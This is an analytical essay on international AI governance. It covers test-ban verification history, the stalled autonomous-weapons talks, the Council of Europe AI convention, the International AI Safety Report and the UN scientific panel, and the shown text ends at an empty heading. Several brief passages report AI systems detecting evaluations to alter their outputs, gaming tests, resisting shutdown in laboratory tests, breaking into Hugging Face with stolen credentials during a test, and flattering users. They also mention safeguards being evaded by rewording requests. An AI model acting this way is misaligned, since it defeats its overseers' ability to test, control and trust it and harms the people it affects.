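The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all stayed out of the Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The treaty could still do a lot of good without them because many of the countries with the worst mine problems joined and cleared their land. It also depended on members feeling safe enough to do without mines. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave because of the threat from Russia. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have hoped to copy the Ottawa process, but a similar treaty on the most capable AI systems would achieve much less if the United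 States and China stayed out.

### Finding out whether others would comply

Scientists had a more direct part in arms control when governments asked them how to detect cheating, which is a different task from assessing a hazard. Someone could know how many cancers a bomb test causes without knowing whether a rival is testing in secret. A government that already accepts the danger may care much more about detecting secret tests.

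The Geneva Conference of Experts, whose report preceded Eisenhower's offer, met in the summer of 1958. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War considered how to detect nuclear explosions from sound waves, ground tremors, radio signals and radioactive debris in the air. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) reports that the British delegation proposed 160 to 170 land stations, each with about ten seismic sensors. The experts agreed on a network that they expected to detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

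The experts did not settle who would work at the stations or who would decide when an inspection was necessary, and the later talks stalled on those points. Their technical agreement did not last either, because new American data suggested that they had badly underestimated how hard it was to distinguish small explosions from earthquakes. The data later proved misleading, but by then opponents of a ban had used them to demand stricter controls.

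By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor nuclear tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. A comprehensive test ban still took almost another thirty years, which suggests that poor monitoring was not the only obstacle.

Governments kept the technical work going in the meantime. In July 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, made up mostly of seismologists. The Group held its 32nd session in August 1991 (Conference on Disarmament, 1991). It worked out how countries could share and analyse seismic data, then ran three large international trials. When governments opened negotiations in 1994, negotiators were to take account of the Group's work under the mandate quoted by the Acronym Institute.

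Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The end of the Cold War was probably the main reason the talks were possible, but the Group of Scientific Experts had spent twenty years preparing, so diplomats didn't have to invent a monitoring system during the talks. The treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, along with others that detect sound waves and sample the air. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, though it was not yet complete.

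The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, some opponents still doubted that it was verifiable, and others wanted to keep the option of testing. Better monitoring could address the doubts about verification but not the wish to keep testing as an option.

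### Whether AI is more like a weapon or a pollutant

These cases are a reasonable comparison for AI. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading systems, and the two governments are military rivals. Each expects AI to strengthen its armed forces and would worry that the other might cheat on a treaty. AI is also unlike biological weapons in 1969 and landmines in 1997, which many officers thought they could do without. If this comparison is right, the prospects for a treaty depend mainly on relations between the two governments, perhaps after a serious accident, and another report on the dangers will not change those prospects much. The comparison also offers some hope, since three governments wrote the Partial Test Ban in less than two weeks once they wanted it.

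The main argument for comparing AI with environmental problems is that people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Many experts doubt that it could cause a catastrophe, whereas by 1968 nobody doubted that a nuclear bomb could destroy a city. Governments might therefore learn more from an assessment of AI than they could have from one on nuclear war. Among the arms control cases, fallout is the closest match, since it caused delayed harm that people could estimate but not see. It is also the case in which an international assessment probably had the most influence.

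Unlike the bombs that governments owned and agreed not to test, AI is a commercial technology that private companies sell to millions of customers, so limits on it could impose costs across the economy. In this respect, AI is more like fossil fuels than CFCs, and judging by the climate talks, better science may not be enough to persuade governments to accept such costs.

Finally, some AI dangers would threaten the country that built the system. If a developer lost control of it, the developer's own country might well suffer first. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to impose limits, as the United States had with CFCs, and less reason to fear that a rival would gain by cheating. An assessment could help convince a government of the danger, but if that government saw AI mainly as a weapon, the assessment might just make the technology look more powerful.

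The military comparison seems stronger for a treaty that limits the most advanced systems, because the United States and China would both have to agree and each would want to check on the other. Checking could be harder than with nuclear tests, because other countries can detect the tremor from an underground explosion, but training an AI system produces no comparable signal. Satellites can show where a large data centre is, but not what its computers are doing. Inspectors or monitoring devices might have to go inside, which is the sort of access Khrushchev refused.

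A joint American and Chinese technical group on verification would therefore be a more encouraging sign than another report on the hazard, especially if it tested its methods in working data centres. Even then, the seismologists' experience is a reason not to expect a treaty soon. They began meeting in 1976, and the test ban they prepared for still cannot take effect until nine more countries ratify it.

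## Autonomous weapons and the Council of Europe convention

Governments have twice tried to write binding rules for AI without first asking an international scientific panel to assess the danger. At the UN in Geneva, they have been discussing weapons that choose their own targets since 2014, and on 21 November 2026 they again failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, completed a binding convention on AI in about two years, but the convention's duties are general and it does not cover defence.

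### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone activates the weapon, which then attacks when its sensors detect something that fits a stored description. That person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. A drone is not autonomous if a remote pilot decides what it hits, when and where. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

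Many weapons are harder to classify. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of an attack. If the pilot has already chosen a tank, the software only completes the attack, but if it can switch to another vehicle on the way, it is choosing a target.

The laws of war already apply to all these weapons. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons also need rules of their own. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks they do. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes the weapons as already in use and spreading fast, and calls for a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons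 and those that target people, and restricts the rest.

### Twelve years of talks

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty whose consensus rule led supporters of a landmine ban to negotiate the Ottawa treaty outside it. The CCW is a framework convention to which members add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. They adopted the most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003.

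In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, urged countries to suspend work on autonomous weapons. Heyns was a lawyer, and his argument was mainly legal and ethical. A coalition of charities began campaigning for a ban the same year. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their first informal meeting on the subject in 2014 and created a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. Despite its name, the group is a negotiating body rather than a scientific panel, and its members are government delegations acting on instructions from their capitals.

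The group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, but a review conference in 2021 could not agree to start treaty negotiations. In 2023 the CCW's members gave the group a more specific task. According to an official UN record (2025), it was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Delegates could therefore draft much of what a treaty might contain without agreeing that the result would be a treaty.

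They spent 30 days in formal meetings over the next three years. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Part of the definition was still in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark words they have not agreed on.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains an agreed description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on risk and accountability. The chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called this "a monumental result" at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had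 brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian news report, says American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

### The November 2026 conference

Most governments wanted to go further. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained. But the quoted wording does not require the instrument to be binding, so support for a treaty is lower than the vote suggests.

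*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, gives a better measure of support, counted halfway through the review conference in November. The coalition wants a treaty, but press reports give similar figures, from nearly 100 to slightly more than 100. If all 98 states belong to the CCW, they make up about three quarters of its 128 members. That would have been enough under the two-thirds rule that negotiators used for the Mine Ban Treaty, but the CCW's consensus rule lets any one member block a decision.

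Russia used this power from the first day, when it blocked the agenda. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings. Two years earlier, Russia had refused to accept the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers, so delegates met informally instead (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

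Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, suggested extending the timeline to 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to that proposal.

| Stage | What governments would do |
|---|---|
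| Schialer's proposal, 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
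| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Supporters of a treaty had conceded that the instrument might not be binding, but Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. The head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Under the final text, the expert group has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. CCW members would then have to adopt it by consensus, so Russia and the United States could each block it again.

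Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, holds both Russia and the United States responsible. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, diplomats told the newspaper that Russia had acted in bad faith but that American delegates had looked for a compromise, even though Washington was also reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

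Other states' positions are less clear. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet it also reports that European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, supported a protocol or were open to one. Because Russia was certain to object, the others never had to decide whether to block a treaty themselves. A change of policy in Moscow might therefore not be enough to produce one.

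Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International described the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years," according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

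Some campaigners now want to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did to ban landmines and, in 2008, cluster munitions. Such a treaty would not bind Russia, but it might discourage other countries from buying or building the weapons. That could matter a good deal because autonomous weapons are becoming cheap enough for small armies and armed groups.

### Whether an assessment would have helped

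A scientific assessment probably would not have changed the result in November, because the main disagreement was about military advantage and who decides how much human control is enough. At the September meeting, Russia's delegate said that existing law fully covers these weapons and that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions. He also claimed that the weapons had major advantages and argued that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Scientists could test whether the weapons have some of these advantages, such as hitting fewer civilians. But Russia is at war and wants to keep using and improving its weapons, and a panel's report would not remove that interest.

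No existing body is well placed to write such a report anyway. The UN Panel's mandate excludes military AI.

The best counterargument is that governments lacked a shared technical definition for most of these twelve years. Britain said in 2017 that an autonomous system must be able to understand "higher-level intent". In 2018 China proposed a definition limited to weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn beyond what their makers expected. Hardly any real weapon met either description. A government using such a definition could support a ban without giving up any weapon it owned, and delegates with different definitions could spend years talking about different machines. An independent panel of engineers and military lawyers might have agreed on a definition well before 2026.

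A panel could also have studied how predictable these weapons are. The ICRC's case rests partly on the claim that users cannot foresee the weapons' effects. Engineers can test that claim, at least for particular systems in particular conditions. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, some participants complained in January 2026 that the draft omitted previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Published test results might have made that language harder to drop.

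But confusion probably does not fully explain the narrow definitions. A government that wants to protect its own weapons has good reason to define autonomy so that it excludes them, and could reject a panel's definition for the same reason. The events of 2026 also count against this argument. In September governments agreed on a description of the weapons, but eleven weeks later they still could not agree to negotiate. Eleven weeks is a short time, so the next two years will be a better test. If governments keep the agreed description and still cannot decide in 2028 whether the instrument should bind them, it will be hard to blame a lack of shared definitions.

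### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law had mainly legal origins. In 2020 a committee appointed by the Council's member states completed a feasibility study of how AI could affect people's rights and where existing law left gaps. The study was useful expert work, but it was not an international scientific assessment of what advanced AI systems can do or how likely they are to cause a disaster.

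Negotiations on the convention began in 2022 and ended in March 2024. The Council's members took part, as did the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, the day the interim AI Safety Report appeared. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September, more than four months before the first full report. Because negotiations ended before either version was published, the report cannot explain why governments wrote the treaty.

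Countries that ratify the convention must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. More specifically, they must:

- apply principles such as transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability
- give people effective remedies when AI systems violate their human rights
- identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to rights and democracy
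- consider whether to ban or suspend particular uses
- report on their progress to a conference of the parties

These duties are binding, but they leave governments much choice. The convention doesn't limit how capable an AI system may be or require companies to pass a safety test before releasing one. Countries must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a government whose laws already meet the standard can comply without passing new ones. The European Union had approved its much more detailed AI Act before the convention opened for signature.

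The exemptions remove most of what major powers would have fought over. The treaty does not cover national defence, because the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 excludes it from the organisation's remit. Countries also do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

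The convention fully covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each country may either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. The United States reportedly pushed for this choice, which critics said would let governments regulate their technology companies lightly. A company that trained a dangerous model and kept it in its own laboratory might avoid the convention's obligations through either this option or the research exemption.

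Ten parties signed the convention on the day it opened, including the United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. A year after opening, it had not met this requirement, even though it imposes only light duties.

The treaty's conference of the parties could later discuss more specific rules, and scientific assessments might help then, as they did with ozone and acid rain. But specific limits on advanced AI would raise the same questions of cost and military advantage that negotiators avoided in 2024. China and Russia took no part in those negotiations. The Biden administration signed the treaty for the United States less than five months before it left office, leaving the decision on ratification to its successor.

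## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report was governments' first attempt to obtain an international assessment of AI risk. The weapons talks and the Council of Europe convention had no such assessment behind them. Between the report's first and second editions, its experts became more certain about what AI systems can do but still disagreed about how likely the worst outcomes are. Because no government has to approve the text, the experts can publish about two months after they stop collecting evidence, but publication does not commit any government to the findings.

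The series began in November 2023, when governments at the Bletchley Park summit agreed to support a shared review of the science. Britain commissioned it, and the UK AI Security Institute runs the secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the Turing Award.

| Date | Publication | Occasion or subject |
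|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | The Seoul summit |
| January 2025 | First full report | The Paris summit in February |
| 15 October 2025 | First key update | New capabilities and what they imply for risk |
| 25 November 2025 | Second key update | Safeguards and risk management |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full report | The Delhi summit later that month |

The International AI Safety Report added short key updates because a yearly report goes out of date too quickly. The first full report was finished on 5 December 2024, but before it appeared, OpenAI released early results from a new model, o3. In a late note to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a reasoning test that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. By October, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio,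 Clare and Prunkl, was arguing that no single annual report could keep up. The first update warned that models could recognise when they were being evaluated and change their outputs, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

### How the experts write it

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how the second edition is produced. A team of just over 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers use the comments they find appropriate, and Bengio has final responsibility for the report.

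The government nominees "provided technical feedback only" and do not endorse any policy. For the first edition, 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a panel member. Some governments chose academics, while others chose officials, such as Canada's chief science adviser. China nominated a member for both editions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries on the second panel, without the United States, which declined to back that edition.

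Bengio's team produces its report faster than the IPCC does, and without negotiating each line with diplomats. But a minister who dislikes a finding can truthfully say that the government only sent comments, which the team was free to ignore. The lack of government approval may weaken the report less than it seems to, since oil exporters disputed the IPCC's text even after it was approved. Still, approval helped the ministers who wanted to act at the 1996 climate talks in Geneva, and AI ministers have no equally accepted text to cite.

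There are two other possible objections to the procedure. The first is that Britain commissioned the report and supplies part of its staff, while most of the UN's 193 members have no nominee of their own, so officials in those countries may regard it as somebody else's project. Bengio (2025) thanked Britain for agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence, which addresses Britain's influence but not the lack of nominees. The second is that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both editions, and OpenAI reviewed the second. These companies know things about their systems that nobody else does, but they also have a large financial interest in the report's conclusions.

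### The findings in 2026

The second edition drops the first edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to focus on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This narrower focus may make the report more useful for a treaty, because a cyberattack or an engineered disease crosses borders more easily than a copyright dispute, and Dimitrov's comparison of forests with ozone suggests that governments need evidence of cross-border harm. But the second edition focuses on these risks partly because scientists understand them least.

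By late 2025, leading AI systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. AI agents, which act with little human supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The same generation of systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Bengio and colleagues think that by 2030 progress could plausibly stall, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. That range is too wide to help a government much with planning.

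Criminals already use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images, though nobody has reliable figures on how often. *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, a story in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, cites research in which people mistook AI-written text for human writing 77% of the time and AI voices for real speakers 80% of the time. In experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing can. Researchers have documented such manipulation outside the laboratory but do not think it is widespread.

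AI systems also cause harm that nobody intended. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Agents are riskier because people have fewer chances to catch a mistake before it does damage. On wider social effects, the International AI Safety Report cites early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking. It also notes that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of greater loneliness.

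Safeguards have improved, but people can still get around many of them by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most of their commitments are voluntary. According to the International AI Safety Report, several imperfect safeguards together work better than any one alone. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards.

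Bengio and colleagues call the evidence base for these risks "uneven". They consider the evidence on AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities robust. For other risks, especially those that depend on future systems, the evidence consists of "modelling exercises, laboratory studies under controlled conditions, and theoretical analysis".

### Changes between the two editions

| Risk | January 2025 | February 2026 |
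|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | One company had raised its rating of its best model's risk from "low" to "medium" | Several companies had added safeguards because they could not rule out that new models would help novices |
| Cyberattacks | State-backed groups were exploring AI | Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in attacks |
| Loss of control | Current systems lacked the capabilities, and experts disagreed widely about the next several years | Current systems still lacked them, but were improving in relevant areas |
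| Jobs | Many economists expected new jobs to offset losses at least partly | Economists disagreed. Total employment showed no effect, but demand for some junior workers seemed to be falling |

The experts reached firmer findings on what models know about biological weapons. In one study, the model o3 did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. Researchers use separate tests, called uplift studies, to investigate whether such knowledge would let an amateur make a weapon. They give one group an AI system and another only the internet, then compare how well the groups do, usually on a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. Early studies found little or no effect, but they were small and soon out of date. A later study by the AI company Anthropic found that a model without safeguards helped substantially.

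Some experts still think most novices would fail to obtain the equipment and materials or to do the laboratory work. Better evidence may come slowly, because governments classify much of the relevant data and researchers who study the question too directly risk breaking national security laws, or even the Biological Weapons Convention.

The evidence on cyberattacks grew faster. The 2025 edition described systems that could handle low- and medium-complexity tasks. A year later, an AI system in a competition had found 77% of the flaws organisers planted in real software, and one developer had reported that an attacker automated 80–90% of the work of a break-in. Bengio and colleagues judged AI "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing, but probably less important than other causes of the growth in data theft. Neither edition concluded whether attackers or defenders would gain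 more.

The International AI Safety Report also stated in February 2026 that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete cyberattack in the real world. This was out of date by July. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* recounts that OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test that month used stolen or compromised credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

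Loss of control was the most disputed of these risks in 2025. The experts broadly agreed that existing systems could not permanently escape human control. They disagreed about the next several years: "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 report again found that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but added that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests.

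Seven months later, the UN Panel took a graver view. Bengio, who also co-chairs that body, said that the Hugging Face attack had combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, "in a real system, not a laboratory". This is a big change from February, partly because the two bodies define loss of control differently. The AI Safety Report defines it as people having no clear path to regaining control, while the UN Panel defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. Since people did eventually stop the attack, it comes much closer to the UN Panel's definition.

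The comparison with ozone is not encouraging. AI experts can examine real cases of cyberattacks, and they agree about that risk about as much as ozone scientists agreed about theirs by 1986, when the dispute was mainly about the size and timing of the damage. But some AI experts still doubt that loss of control will ever happen.

### The evidence dilemma

AI systems change faster than researchers can study their effects, so governments have to choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence that may come too late. The International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, calls this the evidence dilemma. The 2025 edition warned that early measures might be "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk. The 2026 edition warned more strongly against acting too early, saying that governments could entrench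 ineffective rules or adopt harmful ones.

The UN Panel's version is less balanced. It appears in a press release that Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) summarises, and it warns that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, without mentioning the risk of acting too soon. A government that wants to delay would therefore find the AI Safety Report easier to quote.

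I think the dilemma is real but somewhat overstated, since waiting is not the only way to get evidence. The 2026 edition notes that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. A government could require them to report accidents and share test results, which would improve the evidence and do little harm if the danger proved small. Regulating too early is also easier to correct than regulating too late. Legislators can repeal a bad law, though they often don't, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded its trained parameters.

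Another way to ease the dilemma is to agree in advance on what evidence should trigger action. According to the 2025 edition, some companies and governments were developing rules under which new signs of danger trigger specific safeguards, while others would require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The Montreal Protocol's review clause worked on a similar principle. Measuring ozone did not affect the result, but if AI models behave differently when they detect a test, regulators may not find out that a model has crossed the agreed threshold.

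### What governments have done with it

Governments have used the report mostly as background for discussion. In a joint foreword to the first edition, the French and British ministers wrote that it laid the foundation for important discussions in Paris. But the statement that about 60 countries signed there in February 2025 was mainly about access to AI, jobs, energy and development. It commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted their voluntary commitments, but proposed no limits based on the report's findings about weapons or loss of control. Neither the United States nor Britain, which had commissioned the report, signed the statement.

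The Delhi summit in February 2026 had a similar emphasis. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote in a foreword to the report's second edition that safety and security remained critical priorities. He also tied AI safety in poorer countries to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data, topics the report does not focus on. Declarations from these summits are not binding, whatever their emphasis.

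The report has had a clearer influence on research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which researchers, AI developers and government representatives contributed, draws its list of priorities partly from the report. Bengio and three of the report's senior advisers sat on its 14-member steering committee, so the document is weaker evidence of convergence than it would be from an independent group. In Germany, the computer scientist Antonio Krüger, a member of the report's advisory panel, used the report's publication to call for a national AI safety institute, according to DFKI's *2026 international ai safety report published*.

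The International AI Safety Report has reached law indirectly. In June 2025 a group of experts advising California's governor cited the first edition in their own report on frontier AI. State lawmakers drew on the group's work for a law, signed in September, that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In Europe, Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. This is the route through government work that Haas described. In both places, though, legislators or officials had already decided to regulate AI. An international treaty would need the same decision from governments that have not yet made it, including the US government, which left the advisory panel.

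## The UN scientific panel on AI

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate from the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote. It published a preliminary report in July 2026 and a brief on loss of control in September. Its findings mostly match those of the AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned for a smaller group of countries. But Yoshua Bengio helps lead both projects, which also share several other experts and some of their main data. This overlap weakens their agreement as evidence that the findings are correct. The agreement is better evidence that experts from rival countries can accept them.

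### Members and mandate

In September 2024 governments promised a scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325. In February 2026 it appointed 40 members for three-year terms, although the United States voted against the appointments. Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, reports that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany and one each from the rest, including Russia, Iran and Israel. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, co-chairs the panel with Bengio.

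According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Governments therefore have no say over the text, although they choose the experts. The two Chinese members do not commit China to a finding by accepting it, whereas China's own delegates approve each IPCC summary.

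The UN Panel's mandate leaves out military AI. That probably made the Panel easier for large states to accept, but it also keeps the Panel from assessing the uses that would make the United States and China most reluctant to sign a treaty.

The UN Panel must also be relevant to policy without prescribing it. At the launch of the preliminary report, a reporter asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio replied that recommendations would make the work "very politicized" and damage the members' ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it did not prescribe policy.

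The members do not always keep to this rule. Their report says AI agents are a change that "demands action" and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between companies, governments and scientists. These recommendations are mild, but a government that distrusts the UN will notice that a UN body has suggested a larger role for the UN.

### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety. The panel's members wrote it in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. Ressa summarised it in three claims: progress is not slowing, power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed.

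The evidence on AI progress comes mostly from benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. One study found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. But benchmarks are becoming less useful as models score almost perfectly on a growing number of them, sometimes because they memorised the answers in training. Companies also design most of the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share.

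The report estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. The concentration of computing power would make a treaty simpler in one respect, because two countries could limit most frontier development between them. The report also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, are not engaged in major talks on AI governance.

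The report's strongest warnings are about control of AI. There are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The report warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no probability for them.

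Much of the rest focuses on harms that are already happening and on benefits. In 11 countries of the global South, people have made sexualised deepfakes of an estimated 1.2 million children. Chatbots that flatter and agree with their users have played a part in severe mental health incidents, including deaths. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, alongside a care network that could treat them, but it works poorly or not at all in most of the world's 7,000 languages. A minister in Dakar may find these subjects more relevant than the risk of a model escaping from a laboratory in California, and so have more reason to read the report.

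### What the members could not settle

The report also lists subjects on which the members cannot yet draw confident conclusions. They include:

- whether productivity gains in particular tasks will add up to growth across whole economies
- how AI will change the labour market, especially for people at the start of their careers
- how far AI increases the danger that terrorists or other private groups will use chemical or biological weapons

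Estimates of AI's economic effect vary widely. In conservative forecasts, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output grows about tenfold while wages fall sharply.

The gap on weapons matters most for a treaty, since an engineered disease would cross borders easily. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but nobody knows how large the danger is. Ozone scientists in 1987 were also unsure how large the damage would be, but they agreed on what caused it, whereas experts on biological weapons still disagree about what stops amateurs from making them.

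### What the members agreed to

The UN Panel works by a loose form of consensus. According to a disclaimer in the report, members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings ("unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous"), and no member has to endorse every point. At the launch, Ressa described a stricter standard, calling the contents "the minimum we all agree on". The two descriptions don't fully match, and the written one is safer to rely on.

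The report records no votes or dissents and, unlike the IPCC, does not attach confidence levels to its findings. Readers therefore cannot tell a finding that all 40 members share from one that several doubted. On elections, for example, one passage refers to documented cases of AI deepfakes heavily influencing the result, while a later one says that some experts dispute whether recent cases were AI-enabled interference. The members may have disagreed, or they may have run out of time to reconcile the two passages.

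Ressa argued that consensus makes the report cautious, because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That is plausible for the subjects the members argued about. But people with six weeks to cover seven domains will let some of their colleagues' sections through without much scrutiny, and those sections could exaggerate as easily as understate.

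### The brief on loss of control

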